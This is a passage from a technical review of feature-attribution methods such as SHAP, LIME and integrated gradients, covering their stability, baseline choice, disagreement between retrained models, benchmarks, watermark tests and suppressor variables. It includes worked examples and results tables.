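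Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss the objection themselves, writing that someone debugging a model may want the explanation to include every quirk, whereas someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so. The second aim is reasonable, but if an explanation is more stable than the model, it describes a smoothed version of the model, and the reader should know that.

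*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast attributions from SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous features can change as the input changes. The limit does not depend on the number of features, but it is higher for steeper models and narrower sampling. For example, the gradient of $|x|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ passes through zero with a slope of about $0.8/\sigma$. Wider noise makes the attribution steadier but averages over a larger region, which is the same trade-off as in LIME's neighbourhood width.

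*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that stability also depends on the model: explanations tend to be steadier for models that are smooth between nearby inputs. A poor score can therefore be due to the model, the explainer or the random seed. The measure is most useful for comparing explainers on one model with the seed fixed, and even then a lower score is not necessarily better.

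### Changing how a feature is encoded

Some changes of encoding, such as recording age in months and converting it back before the model uses it, leave the model's output the same for every case. Attributions should also stay the same, and exact SHAP values do, because they depend only on the model's outputs for different combinations of features.

Integrated gradients can fail this test. For example, it attributes one third of $x_1x_2^2$ to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. If the data instead contain $u=x_2^2$, the same model becomes $x_1u$, and each feature gets half. The prediction is the same, but the straight path between the baseline and the input now passes through different intermediate inputs.

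Binning is different because it discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied it in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using boosted trees trained on American census data. Age ranked first in the explanation of one person's predicted income, with an attribution of 0.99. They then sorted age into 12 equally wide bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin. The model stayed the same, but age's attribution fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth.

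They also report that age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. They trained a new model for each encoding in those experiments, so the figure includes the effect of changes in the model. The data set has eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only because the ranking lists each category of a categorical feature, such as occupation, separately.

A company could hide its use of a protected feature by changing how the data is encoded. Hwang and colleagues imagine a vendor that gives an auditor its model and processed data. They used an optimiser to find age bins that lowered age in the importance ranking, while requiring the attributions to reproduce the original decision at least as often as they did with equally wide bins. The attributions reproduced it in at least 88% of cases. On data about public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought the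 importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data processing as well as the model.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explains why SHAP responds to binning even when nobody touches the model. KernelSHAP's altered rows mix values from the explained input and a background row. Binning changes each age separately, so it makes no difference whether one bins the ages before or after mixing the rows. If $q$ is the binning step and $B$ the background data, then

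$$\phi(f\circ q;\,x,\,B)=\phi(f;\,q(x),\,q(B)).$$

Patel compared two explanations in 12 cases and found no difference between them. The first explains a model that bins its input, and the second explains the unchanged model for a different input, using different background data.

Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for each year of age, the applicant is 30, and the background ages are 30, 40, 50 and 60. Her age gets an attribution of $0.01\times(30-45)=-0.15$. If every age under 50 is replaced with 35 and every other age with 55, the background average is still 45, but the model treats her as 35, and her age gets −0.10. This is the correct attribution for a 35-year-old, but it misleads an auditor who takes it to describe the model's decision about a 30-year-old.

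The identity does not hold for LIME, which draws its samples and fits its surrogate using the original ages, even when the model bins them before predicting.

Patel also compared how much the two methods respond to binning. He trained a random forest to predict income from 12 features, froze it, and explained 120 test cases with age in its original form and in 3, 5 or 10 bins. The bins were either equally wide or held roughly equal numbers of people. He turned off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have binned age in every condition. To measure noise, he reran each explainer on the unbinned data with new seeds. The table gives the median change in age's attribution as a multiple of this noise.

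| Age bins | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equally wide | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equally wide | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equally wide | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equally full | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equally full | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equally full | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The change from binning exceeded the noise in all six conditions for SHAP and in two for LIME. Binning may still have affected LIME where the value is below 1. Patel used the same random samples with and without binning, so even small effects show up, but someone comparing two ordinary runs could not tell them from noise.

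The multiples for SHAP are large partly because its noise was low. Patel seems to have used the same 40 background rows in every run, so the noise would not include variation from redrawing them. In absolute terms, SHAP's median change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability with three equal-width bins and about 0.1 points with ten.

Binning barely changed the rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations with and without it was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features were typically the same. For LIME, a new seed changed the ranking more than binning did. A large change for one person, such as the fall from first to fifth place in the example by Hwang and colleagues, is compatible with small changes for most people. But these results suggest that such falls are unusual when nobody chooses the bins to produce them.

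Patel offers three possible reasons for LIME's weaker response. SHAP's attributions must account for any change in the output, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also fits a straight line across several bins, which smooths out the steps. Its greater noise may also hide real effects. The experiment cannot show which of these reasons is correct, and none of them makes LIME the more faithful method. A single author ran the experiment on one feature, one data set and one type of model, so the multiples in the table may not hold in other settings.

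These changes would be hard to detect from the model's accuracy. The forest's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by income, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. Yet in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the bins, SHAP's attribution for age changed by much more than its noise while the predicted class stayed the same. A company that bins a feature before explaining a decision should record the bins with the explanation, even if the model passes its accuracy checks.

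### The baseline of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's distance from its baseline value, $x_i-x'_i$, by the gradient accumulated along the path. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates these two factors. If a feature equals its baseline value, the distance is zero, so the attribution is also zero, however the model uses the feature.

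A model that detects dark pixels could output $1-x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is black, the output is 1. With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is 0, although its darkness is the only reason for the high output. With a white baseline, the attribution is $(0-1)\times(-1)=1$.

The same thing happens with other baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, with the average state as the baseline. All three variables get small attributions near the centre of the system's range, where they are close to their averages. A scientist could easily conclude that the variables matter less to the model there.

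The method explains the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so it correctly gives zero to a feature that has the same value in both. SHAP does the same if the baseline is the only background case. However, people read an attribution map as showing which parts of the input the model uses. Sarpong and Commey say that a baseline of zero mixes up whether a feature is important to the model with whether it differs from zero.

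Attributions should therefore change with the baseline, and completeness usually requires this. A user still has to choose a baseline, and the choice can greatly affect test results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports such a test on 500 photographs. The score is higher if the prediction returns quickly as the top-ranked pixels are restored and is lost quickly as they are removed.

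| Path from baseline to image | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score of ordinary integrated gradients nearly doubles when the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a black image. This is probably because the straight path from black passes through images unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the gradients on such images. The guided and spectral methods take other paths between the same endpoints. The spectral path, which the paper proposes, depends least on the baseline, though the guided path does slightly better when the baseline is the average colour.

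These scores also depend on a baseline, because removing a pixel means replacing it with another value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, if the model is $x_1+3x_2$ and the input is $(0.8,\,0.4)$, replacing the first feature with 0 lowers the output by 0.8 and replacing the second with 0 lowers it by 1.2, so a good ranking should put the second feature first. With a replacement value of 0.3, the drops are 0.5 and 0.3, and the order reverses. The table is good evidence that the choice of baseline matters to integrated gradients, but weaker evidence about which baseline or path is best.

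The choice of baseline does not always matter much. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares several baselines on a text task, finds that they perform very similarly, and settles on zero. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, few of which will be exactly zero, so the blind spot for values equal to the baseline is probably less of a problem for text than for black pixels.

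One remedy is to average attributions over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the best-known version, expected gradients, which draws baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. For the dark-pixel model, baselines spread evenly from black to white give the black pixel an average attribution of 0.5 rather than zero. *FRInGe* also cites Sturmfels and colleagues, who argue for using a distribution of baselines because different baselines represent different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing.

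Averaging over baselines doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as SHAP with the same reference data, so a pixel of average brightness still gets zero. Randomly sampling a limited number of baselines also adds noise. Expected gradients is a sensible choice for comparing a case with the population, but a doctor comparing a scan with one particular healthy scan should use the healthy scan as the baseline.

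### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Retraining can change the model without noticeably changing its accuracy. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make the same prediction for every real case but get different marginal attributions. Both explanations are right, because the models use different inputs. Researchers comparing retrained models have to separate such differences from explainer errors.

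Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. She split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, trained a model at each of 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps coefficients small. For each model, she averaged the attributions over 200 test patients and listed the top 50 genes.

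Average accuracy was 98.4%. The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their gene lists differed much more. With LIME, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never for weakly regularised ones. The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised ones. Models from the two ends of the regularisation range shared roughly 34 of their top 50 genes.

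Noise in the explainer cannot account for this pattern. Bensmail also used SHAP, which has no random step for logistic regression, and the explanations again changed steadily with the strength of regularisation. Within each division, the models were trained on the same patients and differed only in the penalty, so the explanations changed because the models did. If a biologist publishes one such list as the genes that distinguish tumours, the list reflects the choice of penalty as well as the biology.

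The type of model can also affect the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP explanations from four kinds of tree model and logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only cases that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

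The paper calls such models prediction-equivalent, which is too strong. Two models that give a defendant risks of 0.51 and 0.99 put him in the same class, but their attributions must add up to different totals. Logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree models. The tree models' attributions came from TreeSHAP and logistic regression's from KernelSHAP, so some of the disagreement could come from the explainers.

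The paper's main control is weaker than it looks, because the XGBoost models it compared were probably identical. They were trained on the same data with different seeds and had a correlation of exactly 1.000, and the paper concludes from this that the type of model explains the entire gap. But as Bensmail notes, boosted trees are deterministic unless the software samples rows or columns, and the paper reports using default settings, which do not. Neural networks, whose training does depend on the seed, had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another, and 34.4% of those comparisons fell below 0.5. Retraining the same type of model can therefore change the explanation a good deal.

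In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of classifier of similar accuracy to identify heart attacks among 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They report that SHAP's overall rankings agreed on the top three of ten features, but their results also place body mass index third for one model and last for two others, so the agreement cannot have been complete. For one person, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two. The models also gave this person different probabilities, so LIME was explaining different predictions.

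Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about interchangeable features. If some good models rely more on one of two correlated features and other equally good models rely more on the other, a ranking of the two must change from model to model, get the order wrong for some models, or leave them tied. The argument is short and correct. It concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, not its attribution for a single prediction.

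Their other claims need more caution. The authors, who are independent researchers, claim that 68% of 77 public data sets show unstable rankings after retraining. They also state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but that theorem is about methods that have both properties, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The authors verified much of their mathematics with a computer proof checker, but this does not check their survey or their description of other people's work.

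### Averaging explanations over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP importances, which they say brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. Interchangeable features come out tied. For the two equal features, averaging the explanations of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives each feature 0.25, which fairly reflects that a model could use either one.

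SHAP is linear, so if all the models share the same background data, the average of their signed attributions for a case is exactly the SHAP explanation of their average prediction. A bank that makes decisions with the average of 25 models can therefore give applicants the average explanation. If it uses just one of the models, the average may credit a feature that this model ignores. The exact match also fails if one averages the attributions' absolute values, as Caraker and colleagues do.

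Bensmail shows that averaging explanations can hide the effect of choosing a regularisation strength instead of removing it. She simulated 50 researchers who each train models over a range of strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. A typical report shared 41 genes with the closest single model. Which model was closest depended on where the researcher had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). For 43 of the 50 researchers, the reported list combined genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any single model they had trained. None of the 50 reports included the gene HMGCS2.

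She also reconstructed a published method for finding biomarkers and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest model contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Bensmail recommends reporting how much of an averaged list any single model supports. This lets readers distinguish a list that most of the models share from one that appears only after averaging.

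*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a similar check for individual predictions. It is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that agree on the class. When this score was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. The paper derived these thresholds from the same data sets, so the figures may be optimistic. A low score is useful to a researcher who wants to learn about the world from the model. If a model has refused an applicant, a low score doesn't make that model's explanation wrong, but it suggests that an equally good model might have given her different reasons.

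## Tests against a known answer

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know something about the right answer, which nobody knows in full for a large trained model. They therefore use models or data simple enough that the answer is known, or they ask a narrower question that they can answer by running the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues did when they raised and lowered the value of one feature.

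### Models and data with known rules

*OpenXAI* (2022), an early benchmark, used the coefficients of logistic regressions as its known answers. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients got perfect scores on four measures of agreement with those answers. For plain gradients this was almost guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients at every input. Integrated gradients normally also multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline, so given its perfect scores, the software presumably left that factor out.

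Using coefficients as the known answer also penalises methods that measure something else. In the model $2x_1+x_2$, where both features average zero, $x_1$ has the larger coefficient. For the input $(0.1,\,1)$, however, SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.2 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1. This is the correct division of the output, but a test based on coefficients would mark the order as wrong.

Another approach is to generate data from a known rule and train a model on them. The experimenter then knows the rule but can't be sure the model has learned it, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using networks with handcrafted weights. It tests LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on these networks and, for comparison, on trained ones. The correct answer is known for the handcrafted networks, but a method that works on them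 may not work on trained networks.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of artificial data sets whose distribution is known exactly. Researchers can therefore calculate a model's average output when a feature is absent and the others keep their values. XAI-Bench's faithfulness score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the size of the change in output when each feature is removed this way. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and random attributions should score about 0.

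In one of the 2021 experiments, on a neural network trained on moderately correlated features, LIME scored 0.52, SHAP 0.65 and Aas and colleagues' conditional version of SHAP 0.80. The test somewhat favours the conditional version, because both fill in absent features from their distribution given the other features.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more recent XAI-Bench run on a neural network designed for tables:

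| Rule behind the data | Random attributions | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Nonlinear | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Piecewise | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Random attributions scored far above zero here, so these scores are not on the same scale as those from 2021, and 0.62 is not necessarily a good score. On the nonlinear data, the 95% intervals for LIME and SHAP both overlapped the interval for random attributions. On the other data, both methods scored clearly higher than random attributions.

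### What feature correlation does to the scores

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most methods scored above 0.9 on linear data with independent features, and scores generally fell as the features became more correlated. LIME's scores fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. In a conference abstract on XAI-Bench, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) report that correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. They also found that MAPLE, which fits its surrogate to similar training cases, beat Shapley-based methods under high correlation, and that LIME in particular got worse as the number of features grew.

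Part of this fall may come from the scoring. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and both equal 1 in the explained input. If one is removed and replaced by its expected value given the other, it changes only from 1 to 0.99. If the features were independent, it would change from 1 to 0. LIME samples each feature independently, so its attributions for a fixed linear model don't depend on the correlation, but the answer they are scored against does.

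XAI-Bench also offers scores that treat the features as independent. Like the marginal value function, these suit a user who wants to understand the model, while the scores that account for feature correlations, like the conditional value function, suit one who wants to understand the data.

### Removing the top-ranked features

The usual test with real data is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, normally by replacing each one with its average or another neutral value. If the explanation is right, the prediction should change quickly. Researchers call this procedure pixel flipping when they apply it to images.

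Recent results suggest that LIME and SHAP explanations contain real information by this standard, though the amount varies. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across sets of similarly accurate models, using a rank-based faithfulness score on which random attributions get about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

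Sometimes the test barely distinguishes one explanation from another. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the score for a boosted-tree model stayed at about 0.62 whether the researchers removed the top three features or 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. The top three features may have carried nearly all the information the model used, or removing them may have pushed the model into a region where the remaining features no longer mattered, and the score alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

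The second possibility arises because removal, like the marginal value function, can create inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a house with eight bedrooms and only an average amount of floor space. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the earlier model $11x_1-10x_2$ outputs 0 or 1 in every real case, but setting $x_1$ to 0 at $(1,1)$ gives −10.

A removal test would confirm SHAP's large marginal attributions of 5.5 and −5 for this model, because the test and the attributions use the same impossible inputs. Patel cites research showing that someone can deliberately build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the feature it relies on.

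One could instead draw each replacement value from the feature's distribution conditional on the other features. XAI-Bench can do this exactly, because it generates its data from a known distribution. With real data, one has to estimate the conditional distribution, as with the conditional value function.

### Removing features and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered data. The experimenter explains every training case, removes the top-ranked feature from each, retrains the model and measures its performance. The experimenter then repeats this for the top two features, the top three, and so on. A steep fall in performance counts in favour of the explanation.

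The retrained model has seen inputs with missing features, but it is not the model that the explanation described. Suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the original model uses only $x_1$. SHAP with the marginal value function correctly gives $x_2$ zero attribution. If the experimenter removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and performs just as well, so ROAR would suggest that $x_1$ didn't matter. That is true for predicting the outcome, since $x_2$ can replace $x_1$, but $x_1$ was the only feature the original model used.

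Liu and colleagues also warn that retraining can give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because it requires explaining every training case and training a new model for each number of removed features.

### Metrics that rank the methods differently

Liu and colleagues compared several scores on artificial data that imitate a real wine dataset. They matched the real correlations among eleven chemical measurements, assigned the artificial wines quality ratings from similar real wines, and explained a decision tree's predictions.

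| Score | Random | LIME | SHAP | Conditional SHAP | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Monotonicity | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| ROAR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with Shapley values | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Higher is better in every row. MAPLE has the best ROAR score, but its faithfulness score is close to that of random attributions. Conditional SHAP agrees best with the true Shapley values, which are conditional in this benchmark, but it scores worse than random attributions on ROAR. Every method scores close to chance on monotonicity, which checks whether the features' effects follow their ranking as they are added one at a time.

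Some of these conflicts are reasonable because the methods measure different things. Faithfulness here measures what happens when one feature is missing, Shapley values average over all coalitions, and ROAR measures how well a new model performs without the removed features. Still, a paper that reports just one of these scores can make almost any method look good. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions the concern that developers could choose whichever metric makes their own method look most faithful.

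### A benchmark on 32 tabular data sets

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, from May 2026, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification data sets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each data set. Where possible, they explained five cases per class that all three models had classified correctly and five that all three had misclassified.

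Four of the five metrics concern faithfulness and stability. *Faithfulness Estimate* compares attributions with how much the output changes when features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Selectivity* removes features in ranked order and measures how much of the prediction remains. *Average sensitivity* and *max sensitivity* measure how much the explanation changes across 20 slightly altered copies of the input. The researchers grouped the models by how well they predicted, and the table gives the range of the group averages for correctly classified cases.

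| Metric | Better score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Max sensitivity | Lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Feature ablation scores much higher than the other methods on the first metric because, as the researchers acknowledge, the metric and the method use similar logic. Both alter features and record the change in output. KernelSHAP averages a feature's effect over many coalitions, so it would usually score below feature ablation even if its Shapley values were exact. On Selectivity, which also tests faithfulness, the three methods' scores differed by at most about 0.04 within each group.

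LIME looks the least faithful method and, by most of the sensitivity figures, the most stable. Its settings could explain both results. The researchers used a neighbourhood width of 0.1 and a ridge penalty, which together can shrink LIME's coefficients towards zero whatever the model does. They suggest that the width contributed to LIME's erratic faithfulness.

KernelSHAP's poor stability may be partly due to sampling noise, because it used 200 samples per explanation on data sets that averaged 93 features, one of which had 1,776. In three of the ten groups, LIME's average sensitivity was slightly higher than its max sensitivity, which is impossible if both were calculated from the same altered copies on the same scale.

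The fifth metric, complexity, is higher when an explanation spreads importance over more features, and its correlation with the number of features in the data set was 0.71. More accurate models did not reliably have better explanations, and their explanations were often less stable, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the data. The benchmark is useful evidence about these methods at these settings, but its first row is not a general ranking.

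### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test in 2018, mainly for neural networks. The experimenter explains a prediction, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and explains the same input again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned in training.

Failing this test is a serious problem for a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's attributions are correct. A method that computed the correct attributions and then reversed all their signs would still pass, because its results would differ between the two networks.

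The outcome can also depend on how the explanations are compared. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always assigns zero to black pixels, so the outline of an object on a dark background may remain visible after randomization, even if the attributions inside it have changed completely. Someone who compares the two maps by eye could conclude that nothing has changed.

### Planting a watermark

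Tests with a planted cue are closer to what many users need, which is to find out whether a network has learned a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another it appeared on half of each, and a third version had no watermark.

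The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test photographs with the same pattern of watermarks, but it fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attributions reveal shortcuts, they should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 64% of the variation in the watermark area's importance for integrated gradients and 63% for Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. In all three groups of networks, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance, and its importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

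Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow how visually prominent a feature is. The attribution maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which edge detectors sometimes located the relevant shapes better than attribution methods did.

The study shows that a user who sees a highlighted watermark cannot infer that the network learned to associate it with dogs, but it is less clear that the attributions misrepresent the networks. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the test set where most of the dog photographs had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark evidently affected their outputs, so it should get some attribution. The study compares attributions with the watermark's role in the training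 data. A direct test of faithfulness would compare them with how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added.

Another result from Clark and colleagues does point to a fault in how people apply the methods. When they reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed about as well as before. But gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did the same for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. If the baseline stayed at zero, reversing the code changed the baseline from black to white. The bright watermark was then close to the baseline instead of far from it, which would explain the drop in importance.

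Clark and colleagues used only images and did not test LIME. They trained some networks on evenly distributed watermarks, which carried no information about the animal. The watermark could still help these networks, because where it covered part of an animal, subtracting it would make the animal clearer.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model remove noise from another feature. A small laboratory example has the same structure as one analysed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023).

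A substance in the blood measures 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. Each day, the instrument's drift adds either 1 or −1 to every reading, regardless of who is ill. The laboratory also measures a blank sample, whose reading is only the drift. Subtracting the blank from the patient's reading gives a perfect diagnosis, so the best model is $f=\text{reading}-\text{blank}$.

| Patient | Reading | Blank | Output | Attribution of reading | Attribution of blank |
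|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, drift 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ill, drift −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, drift 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy, drift −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the blank alone is useless for diagnosis, because it is 1 for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. The table shows the attributions from SHAP with the marginal value function and from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For the second patient, these methods attribute the diagnosis entirely to the blank rather than to the patient's own reading. LIME without binning gives slopes of 1 and −1 for every patient.

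The conditional value function helps only partly. It assigns the blank zero attribution when the reading is 2 or −2, because the reading alone determines the diagnosis, but it assigns the blank half of the output when the reading is 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the cause as collider bias. Illness and drift both affect the reading, so once the reading is known, the drift provides information about illness. For example, when the reading is 0, a blank of −1 means that the patient is ill.

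Wilming and colleagues prove the general result for a model with two features whose noise is correlated. LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor nonzero attributions. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't avoid the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested how well these methods locate the informative features, using 100 generated data sets of 8×8-pixel images. The signal that distinguished the two classes was on the left, and a distracting pattern overlapped part of it and extended to the right. Linear classifiers learned to subtract the distracting pattern and reached nearly perfect accuracy when the signal was strong.

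The researchers then checked how often a pixel with signal ranked above one without. LIME did little better than chance, at about 60%, and SHAP did moderately well. Both gave importance to pixels on the right, which had no relation to the class.

### An error about the model or about the data?

In the laboratory example, the attributions describe the model correctly. If the reading stays at 0 and the blank changes from −1 to 1, the output changes from 1 to −1. An explanation that gave the blank no attribution would omit half of the formula. The 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues distinguishes features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the outcome; the blank belongs only to the first group.

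Haufe and colleagues argue that people need the second kind of information for most of their purposes, such as making scientific discoveries or checking a model against expert knowledge. For example, a biologist would be wrong to take the blank for a sign of disease. Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. In the example, the output is statistically independent of the blank, because the model includes the blank to remove the drift.

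The distinction matters in audits for discrimination. Suppose the drift is instead a difference between the sexes in the normal level of the substance, and a code for the patient's sex replaces the blank. Sex then gets an attribution of 1 or −1 for every patient, although the model is equally accurate for both sexes and rates them equally likely to be ill. If an auditor had sex removed from the formula because of these attributions, the output would be the raw reading, which averages 1 for one sex and −1 for the other. The change would therefore introduce the bias it was meant to prevent.

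The attributions from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients seem correct about the model here, but readers seem to make an error about the data if they take them as evidence that a feature is linked to the outcome. The methods' promoters share the blame when they encourage that reading. Haufe is an author of both papers by Wilming and colleagues and of the watermark study, so independent replications of the experiments would be welcome, though the algebra is easy to check.

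Suppressors also show a limit of the other tests. Replacing the blank with its average of 0 turns the four outputs into 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the model can no longer diagnose two of the patients. Retraining without the blank reduces the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%. Randomizing the weights changes the blank's attribution. A method that gives the blank credit therefore does well on all three tests, and Haufe and colleagues object that such tests share the flaw of the methods they are meant to check. The objection holds if the goal is to learn about the outcome, but the tests are correct if the goal is to learn what the model depends on.

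### Methods that ignore suppressors

Pattern, a method that Haufe and others introduced in 2014, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the laboratory example, the covariance with the output is 1 for the reading and 0 for the blank. In the 2021 experiment on tiny images, Pattern scored close to perfect when the signal was strong, partly because the right answer was defined as the features statistically related to the class.

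Pattern gives one explanation for the whole model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adapts Pattern to individual predictions of nonlinear models by converting the weights that LIME or KernelSHAP produces. Haufe and colleagues report that this version, PatternLocal, improved results in benchmarks with nonlinear data.

*cc-Shapley* points out that any method that examines features one at a time has the opposite weakness of missing information that exists only in combinations of features. For the staircase light, Pattern would give both switches zero, because neither covaries with the light when all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely.

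## Experiments on finding interactions

The stronger the interactions in a trained model, the more a reader loses when an explanation leaves them out. Researchers measure this by deleting features at random, running the model on the rest, and checking how well the explanation predicts the outputs. They usually report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative if the explanation does worse than always guessing the average output.

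Two earlier toy models, the borrower model and the product $abc$, show how widely the score can vary. The product outputs 1 only when all three features are present. The table treats all combinations of present and absent features as equally likely.

| Explanation | Borrower model | Product of three features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Best linear fit | 0.95 | 0.43 |
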